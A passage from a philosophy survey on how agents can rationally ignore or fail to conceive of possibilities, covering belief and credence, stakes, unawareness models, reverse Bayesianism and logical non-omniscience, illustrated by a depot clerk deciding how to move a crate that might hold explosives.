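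The clerk can do the same with explosives. While she chooses how to move the crate, her credence in them is 0, whereas on Ross and Schroeder's account it remains 0.001 throughout. Ross and Schroeder object that if believing something required credence 1, nothing could override the believer's disposition to treat it as true. Clarke and Greco can reply that the believer has credence 1 only while the context lasts. But then something other than the clerk's current calculation has to change the context, because no loss in a world with credence 0 can affect an expected utility.

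Staffel doubts that this procedure would save effort. Rescaling is easy with three cities, but an agent has opinions on many connected questions, which all have to change together. Reasoning with probabilities is generally NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the number of questions grows. Psychologists also find that people only approximate ordinary conditioning, which involves the same arithmetic. Treating the procedure as an ideal that people fall short of does not help either. Staffel compares this to a university that provides bicycles so students can cross the campus quickly, then forbids them to ride faster than walking pace.

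She concludes that people must use simpler methods, which make them somewhat less coherent. For example, suppose someone has credences of 5, 5, 50, 20 and 20 per cent in five venues. If she ignores the first two and leaves the rest alone, her remaining credences add up to only 90 per cent. Kinney agrees in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* that pseudo-conditionalization is as intractable as exact conditioning, and proposes a different account of how beliefs help.

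This sort of incoherence is often harmless in a decision. Rescaling multiplies the expected utility of every act by the same number, so an agent who skips it will still rank the acts in the same order, provided she uses the same credences for all of them. Skipping it can distort an estimate, but doesn't always. In the tennis example, leaving out Los Angeles without rescaling gives 0.768, which is closer to the exact answer than 0.8 is.

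### Does she still believe it?

Weatherson would agree with Ross and Schroeder that a clerk who could lose 100,000 should take explosives into account and carry the crate. They disagree about whether she then still believes the crate is safe.

For Weatherson, to believe something is to be willing to take it as given when one starts to deliberate. He sets two conditions:

- There must be some possible decision in which the agent would take the proposition as given, so that it holds in every column of her table.
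- She must answer any question that currently interests her in the same way, and for the same reasons, whether or not she is asked to assume the proposition.

Someone who believes that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 will say that it happened six full centuries ago, and will say the same if the question begins "If the battle was in 1415". The clerk can likewise ask herself how she should move the crate, and how she should move it if it holds no explosives. With 100,000 at stake, she answers "by hand" to the first question and "in the lift" to the second, so she doesn't believe that the crate is safe. With 100 at stake, she answers "in the lift" to both, so she believes that it is safe, unless she got her first answer by working out the 9.89, because then she did not take its safety as given.

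Weatherson does not claim that people always adjust their beliefs in this way. He describes a man called Stubbie who navigates with the same street directory whether driving or hiking, though he knows that it shows few of the trails. Stubbie's beliefs do not change with his circumstances, and he is irrational to hold them. Weatherson thinks the stakes primarily affect what a person should believe.

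Ross and Schroeder think that a fully rational agent doesn't change her beliefs merely because her preferences or her credences about unrelated matters change. Suppose Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, and someone offers her a bet that pays a penny if it is and kills her if it isn't. She should refuse, but it would be strange if the offer made her stop believing that steel is stronger. On their account, she keeps the belief and overrides her disposition to rely on it. She also doesn't have to form the belief again once the offer is gone. In later work, Schroeder argues that unstable beliefs are especially troubling when the instability is predictable, as it would be if Stella could foresee losing this belief whenever someone offered her such a bet.

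Weatherson replies that keeping the belief would make Stella's refusal incoherent. She would believe that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, and that if it is, the bet will win her a penny at no cost. So she should believe that the bet will win her a penny at no cost, yet she refuses it even though she would like a penny.

Ross and Schroeder can naturally answer that putting the two beliefs together is a way of treating the first as true, and Stella has suspended her disposition to do that. This answer is consistent, but it means that while the offer stands, Stella has a belief she can't use even to draw an obvious conclusion about the bet.

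The dispute affects how each side solves the original puzzle. Weatherson can say that believing the crate is safe always involves ruling out the explosive worlds, because a clerk who has to take them into account no longer believes it. Ross and Schroeder hold that a believer is only disposed to rule them out. They therefore have to loosen the first of the puzzle's five claims, that believing a hypothesis means ruling out the worlds where it is false, as well as the second, that ruling out a world means giving it zero credence.

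### Knowing what to ignore

The condition for safe exclusion uses ε, the credence of the omitted worlds, and H, what is at stake in them. To check it exactly, the clerk has to weigh the worlds she wanted to ignore. This is easy with two worlds, but then she doesn't need to exclude any, and with a billion the check takes as long as the full calculation. Staffel makes the same point about beliefs in general, and notes that it is closely related to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of how a system can pick out what is relevant without examining everything.

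One reply is that she needn't check at all, because she can act from habit. Holton argues that an agent can't assess each new piece of evidence to decide whether to reopen a question, since the assessment would already reopen it. She has to rely on dispositions she doesn't examine at the time. Ross and Schroeder suggest that a set of beliefs is rational to the extent that good rules or procedures permit it, where good procedures strike the best balance between saving effort and reaching valuable conclusions. They compare this to the moral theory that judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences.

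Someone with more time can then weigh the risk in advance. Suppose the depot moves a thousand crates a year, each with a 0.001 chance of holding explosives. If an explosion is a loss of 100, a habit of using the lift is worth about 1,890 more over the year than carrying every crate. If it is a loss of 100,000, the habit is worth about 98,000 less. A safety officer can do this calculation once and tell the clerk to use the lift only for crates with a clearance stamp, so the clerk never has to think about explosives.

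This makes sense for routine work, but the best procedure will sometimes lead her to ignore a world that would have changed her choice. Ross and Schroeder would then have to call her belief rational even though acting on it has the lower expected utility. That may be the right verdict on someone with limited time, but it means that having a rational belief no longer guarantees that relying on it is the best choice in a particular case.

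Habits also need cues that interrupt them. Staffel lists a change in the stakes, a new feature of the situation, and the thought of a particular way of being mistaken. For example, you may tell a friend that your bus will get you to her house at six, then stop taking this for granted when she says it would be very bad if you were late. According to research by Jennifer Nagel, which Staffel cites, people tend to start reasoning with credences when they move from automatic to deliberate thinking.

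Cues seem to work better in Sarah's case than in the clerk's. Sarah knows that her nephew has an allergy, and thinking about it leads her to ask which sandwich is which. An ordinary crate gives the clerk no such prompt, since the disaster occurs only in the worlds she is ignoring. If nothing brings explosives to mind, she sees little to lose from the lift. So the size of a possible loss can't trigger reconsideration by itself. She has to notice something in the worlds she still considers, such as a missing stamp or an unfamiliar sender.

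She can also respond to the stakes without a full calculation, by setting rough limits on what she ignores. Suppose she is sure that she couldn't lose more than 100 points of utility over the contents, and that the chance of trouble of any kind is below 1 in 100. Leaving out the bad worlds changes the lift's expected utility by at most about 1 point, which is less than its advantage of nearly 2 in the good worlds. She needs only these two estimates, no matter how many worlds there are.

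The method works when the largest possible loss is small, such as the price of a crate of tiles. When a mistake could kill someone, the method lets the agent exclude very few possibilities, because almost every act could kill someone in some far-fetched way. Ignoring every event below a set probability would avoid this problem, but many small risks can add up to a large one.

### Beliefs that survive new evidence

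Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory concerns when evidence should reopen a belief. On this theory, an agent believes a proposition only if her credence in it is high and would stay high, above 1/2 in the simplest version, given anything she might learn that is consistent with her beliefs. The hardest case is evidence that rules out all but one of the worlds she keeps and none of the worlds she excludes. So if there are finitely many worlds, each world she keeps must be more probable than all the excluded worlds combined, unless the excluded worlds have zero credence.

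Suppose the clerk plans to switch the detector on once. She keeps the two safe worlds, with credences of 0.98901 and 0.00999, and excludes the explosive ones, whose credences total 0.001. She passes the test and may believe that the crate is safe. If an alarm sounds, her credence that it is safe falls only to about 0.91.

If she plans to switch the detector on twice, the world with a safe crate and two false alarms has a credence of about 0.0001. That is less than the 0.001 she gives to explosives, so she can't keep that world while excluding explosives. But she can exclude both, and believe that the crate is safe and the detector won't sound twice. The worlds she keeps then have credences of at least 0.0098, and those she excludes total 0.0011. One alarm is consistent with her beliefs, but a second contradicts them, which gives her a clear signal to reopen the question. By then her credence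 in explosives is about 0.91.

The result of the test depends on how finely the clerk divides the worlds. If we leave the detector aside but she also keeps track of ten tosses of a fair coin in the next room, the safe world splits into 1,024 worlds with credences of about 0.00098 each, while the explosive worlds still total 0.001. No single safe world now has a higher credence than the explosive worlds combined, so the test no longer permits her to believe that the crate is safe, even though the coin has no bearing on the crate. Leitgeb accepts that what an agent should believe depends on the distinctions she draws in a given context. The clerk may therefore leave the coin out, but she has to choose a small world before she can use the theory to work out what to believe.

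Staffel adds that the theory keeps reasoning with beliefs separate from reasoning with credences. An agent revises her beliefs by the AGM rules and her credences by conditioning, and the theory ensures that the results fit together. It is not designed for reasoning that mixes beliefs and credences, as Renzo's does when he takes the fare for granted but gives the Broadway train an even chance of stopping.

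The simplest version of the test also ignores the stakes. If the clerk switches the detector on once, her belief that the crate is safe passes whether she could lose 100 or 100,000, but with 100,000 at stake she should still carry the crate instead of using the lift. Raising the threshold from 1/2 to 0.99998, the credence in a safe crate at which the lift becomes the better choice, would stop her from believing that it is safe. But to set that threshold she has to work out how much she would lose in an explosion, and ignoring explosives was supposed to spare her that calculation.

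## The view that some worlds are absent rather than ruled out

A clerk who leaves the coin in the next room out of her table knows about the coin and can add it back. She can't do this with a possibility that has never occurred to her. She assigns that world no credence, not even zero, and she needs no reason for ruling it out because she never did. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) calls this a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A clerk who lacks only information can wonder whether the crate holds explosives, but she can't wonder about it if the possibility has never occurred to her.

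Economists call this condition "unawareness", and they call the discovery of a missing possibility "awareness growth". *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who could allow for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a new continent. Conditioning only removes worlds, so it can't describe his discovery, which added one. Defenders of this view therefore deny that conditioning is the only rational way to change credences. They have to explain how to represent an agent who is missing some worlds, and how she should revise her credences when she discovers one.

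### Why one set of worlds is not enough

An obvious proposal is that an agent is unaware of something if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, test this with an example about Dr Watson. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder would have made the cat howl. Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson infers nothing from the silence, so he still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a canine intruder or no intruder. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because in one of the worlds he considers possible, there was a human intruder and he knew it.

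So Watson seems to be unaware of the human intruder. But the silent night is the only world where he is unaware of the intruder, and in the model he is aware of the silent night. He is therefore aware of being unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

Dekel and colleagues prove that no other definition of unawareness would do better, given four assumptions about any proposition E:

- **Plausibility:** if the agent is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know E.
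- **KU introspection:** she never knows that she is unaware of E.
- **AU introspection:** if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** she knows whatever is true in every world.

Suppose the clerk is unaware of explosives, and let U be the proposition that she is unaware of them.

1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U.
2. By plausibility, she doesn't know that she doesn't know U.
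3. By KU introspection, she knows U in no world, so "she doesn't know U" is true in every world.
4. By necessitation, she knows that she doesn't know U, which contradicts step 2.

So she can't be unaware of explosives, or of anything else.

Dekel and colleagues get a similar result even without necessitation, which looks like the assumption to give up because someone who has never thought of explosives may not know even trivial truths about them. They replace it with the weaker assumption that an agent who is aware of a proposition knows that it implies itself. Together with the other three assumptions, this means that an agent who is unaware of something is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

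The trouble arises because, in standard models, every proposition is either true or false in every world, and whether an agent knows a proposition depends only on the worlds where it is true. "If the crate holds tiles, it holds tiles" and "if the crate holds explosives, it holds explosives" are both true in every world, so they count as the same proposition. The clerk must then know both or neither, although she has thought about tiles and never about explosives.

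Some theorists think this result proves less than its title suggests. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that any non-trivial unawareness already violates necessitation, so necessitation can't be a reason to reject the standard model. He proposes a revised version of the model that allows unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and concedes only that standard models may be inadequate for one of them. Even if these replies succeed, the single set of worlds in such a model is the theorist's, not the agent's, because it must include worlds the agent has never considered.

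### A set of worlds for each vocabulary

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single set of possible worlds with several. Schipper illustrates their approach with a firm whose shares are worth $100. Its owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, but not of an innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen.

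The model has four sets of worlds:

- The fullest set has four worlds, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation.
- Another has two worlds, which differ only in whether there is a lawsuit.
- Another has two worlds, which differ only in whether there is an innovation.
- The poorest has a single world, which leaves both matters out.

The owner considers both worlds in the lawsuit set possible, whichever of the four full worlds is actual. Those two worlds leave out the innovation, so claims about it are neither true nor false there. They also leave out the proposition that he is unaware of the innovation, so he can't know or even consider that proposition. Trivial truths are no longer all the same proposition, since those about lawsuits can be expressed in the lawsuit set and those about innovations can't.

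He also knows that the buyer has not thought of the lawsuit, so he thinks she has in mind only the one world in the poorest set. She thinks the same of him. At a price of $100, he expects to sell something worth $80 or $100, and she expects to buy something worth $100 or $120, so each sees a possible gain and no possible loss.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern earlier kept one set of worlds and added a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of, partly to describe people who miss logical implications. On their account, the agent explicitly knows something only if it is true in all the worlds she can't tell apart and is on her list. Schipper objects that this leaves her with "implicit" knowledge of things she has never thought about, as if Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Using several sets of worlds avoids this, because each set contains only the distinctions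 that someone could draw.

### Making room for a new world

Suppose the clerk has credence 0.6 that a crate holds tiles and 0.4 that it holds glass. A colleague then mentions that the depot sometimes receives explosives. *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) explains that the old possibilities already have all of her credence. She seems to have none left for explosives, and if that possibility starts at zero, conditioning will keep it there.

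Karni and Vierø's answer is that she should take credence from the old possibilities in proportion to what they have. If the new possibility gets credence δ, an old one with credence p ends up with (1 − δ) × p. Here is the result if explosives get 0.2:

| Contents | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Glass | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Explosives | none | 0.2 |

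Tiles are still one and a half times as likely as glass. If she later ruled out explosives, conditioning would return her probabilities to 0.6 for tiles and 0.4 for glass, which is why the view is called "reverse Bayesianism".

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about choice. If two acts have the same outcome in every new world, discovering those worlds should not change which act the agent prefers. Suppose the clerk can choose between a ticket that pays $10 if the crate holds tiles and one that pays $12 if it holds glass. The tickets are worth $6 and $4.80 to her before she thinks of explosives, and $4.80 and $3.84 afterward. Neither ticket pays anything if the crate holds explosives, so thinking of that possibility gives her no reason to change her preference.

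The rule also applies to possibilities that an agent had considered but given zero credence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø treat such cases as ones where someone knows of an act and a consequence but thinks the act cannot lead to the consequence. When she learns that it can, she shifts credence to the worlds where it does, in the same proportional way. So even a clerk with zero credence in explosives could use this rule to raise that credence. The rule specifies how she should adjust her credences once she accepts that explosives are possible, but not how many alarms should make her accept it.

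The rule also doesn't determine δ. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesians are no better off, since their theory doesn't determine an agent's initial credences. The comparison is fair for a single discovery, but a Bayesian needs only one set of initial credences, while an agent whose awareness keeps growing has to pick a new δ with each discovery.

Sometimes she must also divide δ among several new worlds. Suppose the clerk thinks that the lift never jams and that a trolley has a 0.6 chance of staying upright on the ramp, then discovers that the lift jams one time in five. If the two risks are independent, the worlds where the lift works get probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32, and the worlds where it jams get 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) prove in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that when the outcomes of different acts are independent,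 the probabilities of the newly discovered outcomes determine all the rest. They would not expect independence where risks have a common cause. For instance, the chances of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that the ratios should sometimes change. In their example, someone sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not considered. An affair should now seem less likely to him relative to mere friendship, although he had already considered both.

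Anna Mahtani, in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021), gives the example of a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you have credence 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in a lion landing face up. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give 0.1 to Stonehenge landing face up. If you preserve the ratio of heads to lion, each gets 0.45, so tails gets 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, even though you still think the coin is fair. Heads should instead stay at 0.5 and the lion should drop to 0.4, which changes the ratio of heads to lion.

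Karni and Vierø can answer the coin case by treating the discovery as splitting an old world, which their theory already covers. If the clerk learns of a hoist she could use, for example, each old world splits into one where the hoist would work and one where it would fail, and the rule preserves the ratios between the resulting groups. Likewise, the old tails world splits into a lion world and a Stonehenge world, which together keep credence 0.5. This gives the right result, but you can apply the rule correctly only if you already know that Stonehenge is a way of landing tails.

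A similar reply works for the affair, as the clerk's detector shows. After two alarms, her credence in explosives is about 0.91. A colleague then points out that lorries make the same sound when they reverse, which she had never considered. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the new worlds where she heard lorries, and within them gives explosives their original credence of 0.001. Her credence in explosives falls to 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.09. Yet the ratio between her credences in the old worlds, where the detector really did sound, has not changed. Her overall credence falls because the crate is safe in nearly all the new worlds, just as the partner and the best friend are merely friends in all the worlds where they are planning a party.

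So a defender can keep the rule if it applies to old worlds rather than to every old proposition. But then it places few limits on what an agent believes about the crate after a discovery. Those beliefs depend mostly on how much credence she gives the new worlds and how she divides it among them, and the rule determines neither. Romanovskiy adds two counterexamples and concludes that the rule has exceptions but is still useful as part of a general procedure. The rule is appealing because it makes the smallest change that a discovery requires, as conditioning does for evidence. An agent can reasonably start with that change and then ask whether the discovery also affects how she should read her old evidence.

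### "Something else"

An agent who has been surprised before might prepare for the next surprise by adding "something I haven't thought of" to her list of possibilities, which philosophers call a catch-all. The 1998 theorem doesn't forbid this, because its assumptions concern specific propositions. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, so long as he doesn't know what it is. Grant and Quiggin (2006) say in *Learning and Discovery* that to express this, a formal language needs a way to say "there is some proposition that I have not considered". They imagine a physicist who fires electrons at a metal sheet and expects them either to pass through or to be absorbed, but the sheet gives off gamma rays instead. He could have admitted beforehand that something else might happen, but he couldn't have named gamma rays.

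The clerk might base her credence in the catch-all on experience. If one delivery in twenty has held something nobody at the depot had thought of, 0.05 seems reasonable. But to condition on an alarm, she needs the probability of an alarm given "something else", which depends on what the something else is. It is 0.99 for explosives and presumably 0.01 for tea. If the probability of an alarm given the known possibilities is 0.01, her credence in the catch-all after one alarm could be anywhere from 0.05 to about 0.84.

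Romanovskiy argues that a catch-all should have neither a prior credence nor a probability for the evidence. He prefers a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves both indefinite, though he thinks agents don't always have to include a catch-all. The clerk can still compare tiles with glass, because these indefinite values don't affect the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses she can name. But she can't say how probable either hypothesis is overall.

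To make a decision, the clerk also needs a utility for the unimagined outcome. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to agents who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. They assign a likelihood to such discoveries and a utility to consequences that may not exist. This utility can represent how much someone's choices show that she fears or welcomes the unknown, but it may be a poor guide to what she will find. Suppose the clerk thinks the lift has a 0.01 chance of leading to something unimagined, and that carrying the crate has none. If she values the unimagined outcome at −100, the lift is worth 8.9 and she uses it. At −1,000, the lift is worth −0.1 and she carries the crate. She has no obvious reason to choose one figure over the other.

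Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, discusses a related problem that L. A. Paul raised about choices such as having a child, tasting an oyster or going to war. Someone who has never done these things can't picture what they would be like. In Carr's version of the problem, that person's credences don't cover some of the possible outcomes, so the expected utility of the act is undefined. Carr notes that Paul may instead have meant that the person can entertain the outcome "I have a child" but can't assign it a utility. A catch-all would help at most with Carr's version, because it gives the agent a proposition to hold a credence in, whereas in the other version she already has the proposition and lacks only a utility for it.

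Carr also denies that such gaps are failures of rationality. Frank Jackson's character Mary can't conceive of what seeing red is like because she has never seen it, and ideal rationality doesn't require anyone to have seen red. If this is right, an agent can be fully rational and still have worlds missing.

### When the missing worlds matter most

In 2025 effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, debated whether being unaware of some possible consequences undermines their judgements about the far future. One side argued that an act with many unimagined consequences has a range of expected values rather than a single one. Suppose a campaign's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −5 to 8. On this view, the campaign is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as doing nothing. If the two were equally good, adding a benefit of 1 to the campaign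 would make it better, but this only moves the range to −4 to 9, which still includes both losses and gains.

This argument still leaves people able to make everyday choices. They know enough about how a sandwich affects the body to expect no disaster, and they have eaten many sandwiches safely. They do not understand well how consequences unfold over centuries, and they have no record of success in that area. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss a comparison between us and someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of promoting science. Later discoveries can also reverse the apparent effect of an act. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems likely to reduce suffering, unless they respond by eating a larger number of smaller animals.

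Skilled forecasters are a counterexample, since they predict wars and elections better than chance without listing every cause. Proponents of ranges replied that such forecasts involve familiar human behaviour, while the distant future may depend on mechanisms unlike any we know. That seems right, but it supports vagueness more clearly than any particular range. Choosing the ends of a range for unimagined outcomes involves much the same guesswork as choosing a single number, and if −5 to 8 is too wide, the campaign may be better than doing nothing. The argument is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of far-future value, but it doesn't show that no act is better than any other.

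### How people handle what is missing

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that a list of possibilities is incomplete. They gave participants a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent under "all other problems".

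Another group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group, which saw the full diagram, had given these three branches and "all other problems" about 47 per cent in total, so the second group should have put about that much under "all other problems", but they put 14 per cent there. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from about 26 to 43 per cent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

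The participants had presumably heard of ignition trouble, so the study is about possibilities they overlooked rather than ones they couldn't conceive of. Some may also have assumed that a diagram from researchers would include all the main causes. Still, if people assign too little probability to causes they know about, they are unlikely to assign enough to causes they have never heard of.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020) tested Karni and Vierø's rule for awareness growth in two pre-registered experiments with unforeseen events. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one, which suggests that they were not using a catch-all. The version published in 2025, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, reports that people eventually replace their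 whole model of the old world if the rules governing it may have changed. So people seem to keep the old probability ratios when a discovery adds to what they knew, but not when it gives them reason to doubt it. This is roughly what Steele and Stefánsson would recommend.

### Can she do it on purpose?

All these agents lack a world because they never thought of it. If the clerk instead wanted to make explosives inconceivable, so that she could use the lift without worrying, she would have to think of explosives to decide this. An instruction to treat worlds with explosives as inconceivable has to specify those worlds, so anyone who understands it has conceived of them.

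The theorem's assumptions support this. By KU introspection, she can never know that she is unaware of explosives in particular. So even if her plan worked, she couldn't know that it had, and as long as she is checking whether it worked, it hasn't. She could make herself unaware indirectly, such as by taking a drug that erases the memory, or her employer could hire someone who has never heard of explosives. In both cases, someone aware of the worlds decides to exclude them, and the person who later chooses without considering them is not making that decision.

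Carr argues that if it is irrational to change a credence without new evidence, then it is also irrational to drop a proposition from view without evidence, since doing so changes a credence. She claims only that this is sometimes irrational for ideal agents, who have no need to save effort. Her argument therefore doesn't show that Renzo, who was in a hurry, was irrational, but it does count against a clerk who has plenty of time and just finds explosives unpleasant to think about.

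An agent can also deliberately exclude a possibility in a milder way, by not assigning it a credence. Kelley and Neth argue in *Accuracy and Infinity* that Bayesians who let agents choose their initial credences freely should also let them choose which propositions get a credence. Someone may have credences in heads and tails but none in the coin's landing on its edge, because she doesn't take that possibility seriously. It is then missing from the set over which she spreads her credence, but she still knows what it would be for a coin to land on its edge. She will recognise it immediately if it happens, whereas Columbus had to work out what he had found.

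Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, also allow an agent to ignore some features of a situation deliberately, and their main example shows how this can lead to a mistaken inference. A firm will pay a dividend of $4 if demand is strong and it expands, $2 if demand is strong and it doesn't, and $1 if demand is weak. Expansion uses up money, so mid-year profits are low both when the firm is expanding and when demand is weak. An investor who leaves expansion out of her reasoning thinks a $4 dividend is possible, but when she hears that mid-year profits are low, she becomes sure that the dividend will be $1. She has ruled out the $4 dividend even though low mid-year profits are compatible with it.

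Just as this investor leaves out expansion, the clerk can leave explosives out of her table and give them no credence, not even zero, while she chooses between lift and hand. But she has only set them aside, as Ross and Schroeder's agents do, except that those agents still assign a credence to what they set aside. When the detector sounds, she already has the idea of explosives, and she needs a habit of asking whether it applies.

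## Agents who cannot tell which worlds are logically possible

A clerk who has thought of explosives may still be unable to tell whether a world that contains them is consistent. For example, a crate might hold explosives if and only if its two-hundred-digit serial number is prime. About 1 in 460 numbers of that length is prime. The crate's number ends in 7, so it is not divisible by 2 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to about 1 in 184. The clerk then adds up the digits and finds that the total is not a multiple of 3. This means the number isn't either, and the chance rises to about 1 in 123.

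Her credence in explosives is now about 0.008. Using the lift is therefore worth about −800 to her and carrying the crate −8, so she carries it. If she had added wrongly and got a multiple of 3, she would have ruled out the worlds where the number is prime, which may be the only consistent ones. Her way of deciding seems sensible, but the standard theory assumes logical omniscience, so it requires a credence of 1 or 0 before she looks at the last digit.

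Elga and Rayo (2021) describe a starker case in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within Watson's reach. According to the standard theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so looking at the note isn't worth even the tiny effort it takes.

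### What she has worked out so far

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the worlds that matter for a person are the ones she has not yet ruled out, whether or not they are consistent. He called these worlds personally possible. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops this idea into rules for having and changing credences.

According to the betting argument for the probability axioms, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. It requires logical omniscience only if we count just the consistent ones. Pettigrew thinks that restriction is unfair to someone who can't tell which worlds are consistent. She has no such excuse if her bets lose in every world she hasn't ruled out. He therefore requires only that her credences match some way of spreading probability over those worlds,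 which he calls her personally possible worlds.

Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, but hasn't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". The three sentences can be true or false in eight combinations, all of which are personally possible for her. She may therefore have any credences in them, even a lower one in C than in A. Once she notices what C means, she drops four of the combinations. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than the sum of the two.

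Now let her credences be 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. Only one way of spreading probability over the four remaining worlds gives these figures. If she then works out that A and B can't both be true, she drops another world and rescales:

| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/12 | 0 |
| A only | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| B only | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |

The agent's credence in A falls from 0.25 to 0.1. This resembles conditioning, except that she had not assigned a credence to "A and B" beforehand. Pettigrew calls it superconditioning, and shows that anyone who plans to learn in any other way is open to a Dutch book. If several probability distributions match her original credences, the rule permits more than one new credence in A.

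Hacking and Pettigrew argue that a clerk who never reasons, and so keeps every world open, can still be criticized. They rely on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. By an agent's own estimate, free information never lowers the expected value of her next decision, and it raises that value if it might change what she does. Reasoning takes effort, so she should do it when the expected gain outweighs the effort. Suppose the clerk has seen the final 7 but has not added up the digits. Without more information, she will carry the crate for 8. There is about a one in three chance that the number is a multiple of 3, in which case she could safely use the lift for 10. Adding up the digits is therefore worth about 0.67 to her, and a computer that tested the number outright would be worth nearly 2.

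This explains why it is worse to miss an obvious contradiction than a subtle one, because obvious ones take almost no effort to find. It also means that an agent who could reason without effort should be logically omniscient. She need not know everything about the world, since gathering evidence would still take effort.

But the clerk has to calculate the gain from her existing credences, and those may be the problem. If she is already certain that the number isn't prime, she expects to gain nothing by checking. Pettigrew's rules also only remove worlds. One option he suggests is that reasoning rules out a world only if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends not to rule out the actual world. Such a process can still fail occasionally, and a clerk who rules out the actual world because she added wrongly has no rule for getting it back.

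### Learning what follows from what

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed treating logical facts as propositions that an agent can learn in the ordinary way. He was trying to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Einstein's theory of gravity gained support because it accounted for an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, but physicists were already certain of the anomaly, so conditioning on it would have changed nothing. Garber's answer was that they became more confident in the theory by learning that it entails the anomaly.

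Suppose a physicist is certain of the anomaly and has the following credences:

- the theory is true and entails the anomaly: 0.3
- the theory is true and does not entail it: 0.1
- the theory is false and entails it: 0.1
- the theory is false and does not entail it: 0.5

Her credence in the theory is 0.4. When she learns that it entails the anomaly, two worlds remain, and her credence rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. She needs the entailment as a separate proposition. As Pettigrew points out, just dropping the worlds where the theory is true and the anomaly absent would not help her, since she already gave those zero credence.

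The clerk can likewise have a credence in "this number is prime" and condition on a computer's verdict. But Garber still requires her to be certain of every tautology she can build from her sentences with "and", "or" and "not". Ellery Eells objected that some of these are too complex for anyone to recognise. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, add that a smaller language would not solve the problem, because people are limited by the time and effort they have for reasoning.

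Garber's approach also can't cover all logical learning. In his formalism, "the theory entails the anomaly" starts out as a label with no meaning attached. To grasp its meaning, the physicist has to drop any world where the theory is true and entails the anomaly, yet the anomaly doesn't occur. Pettigrew notes that the physicist may have no sentence that is false in exactly those worlds. She would then have nothing to condition on and would have to rule the worlds out directly, as in Hacking's approach.

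### Worlds with contradictions in them

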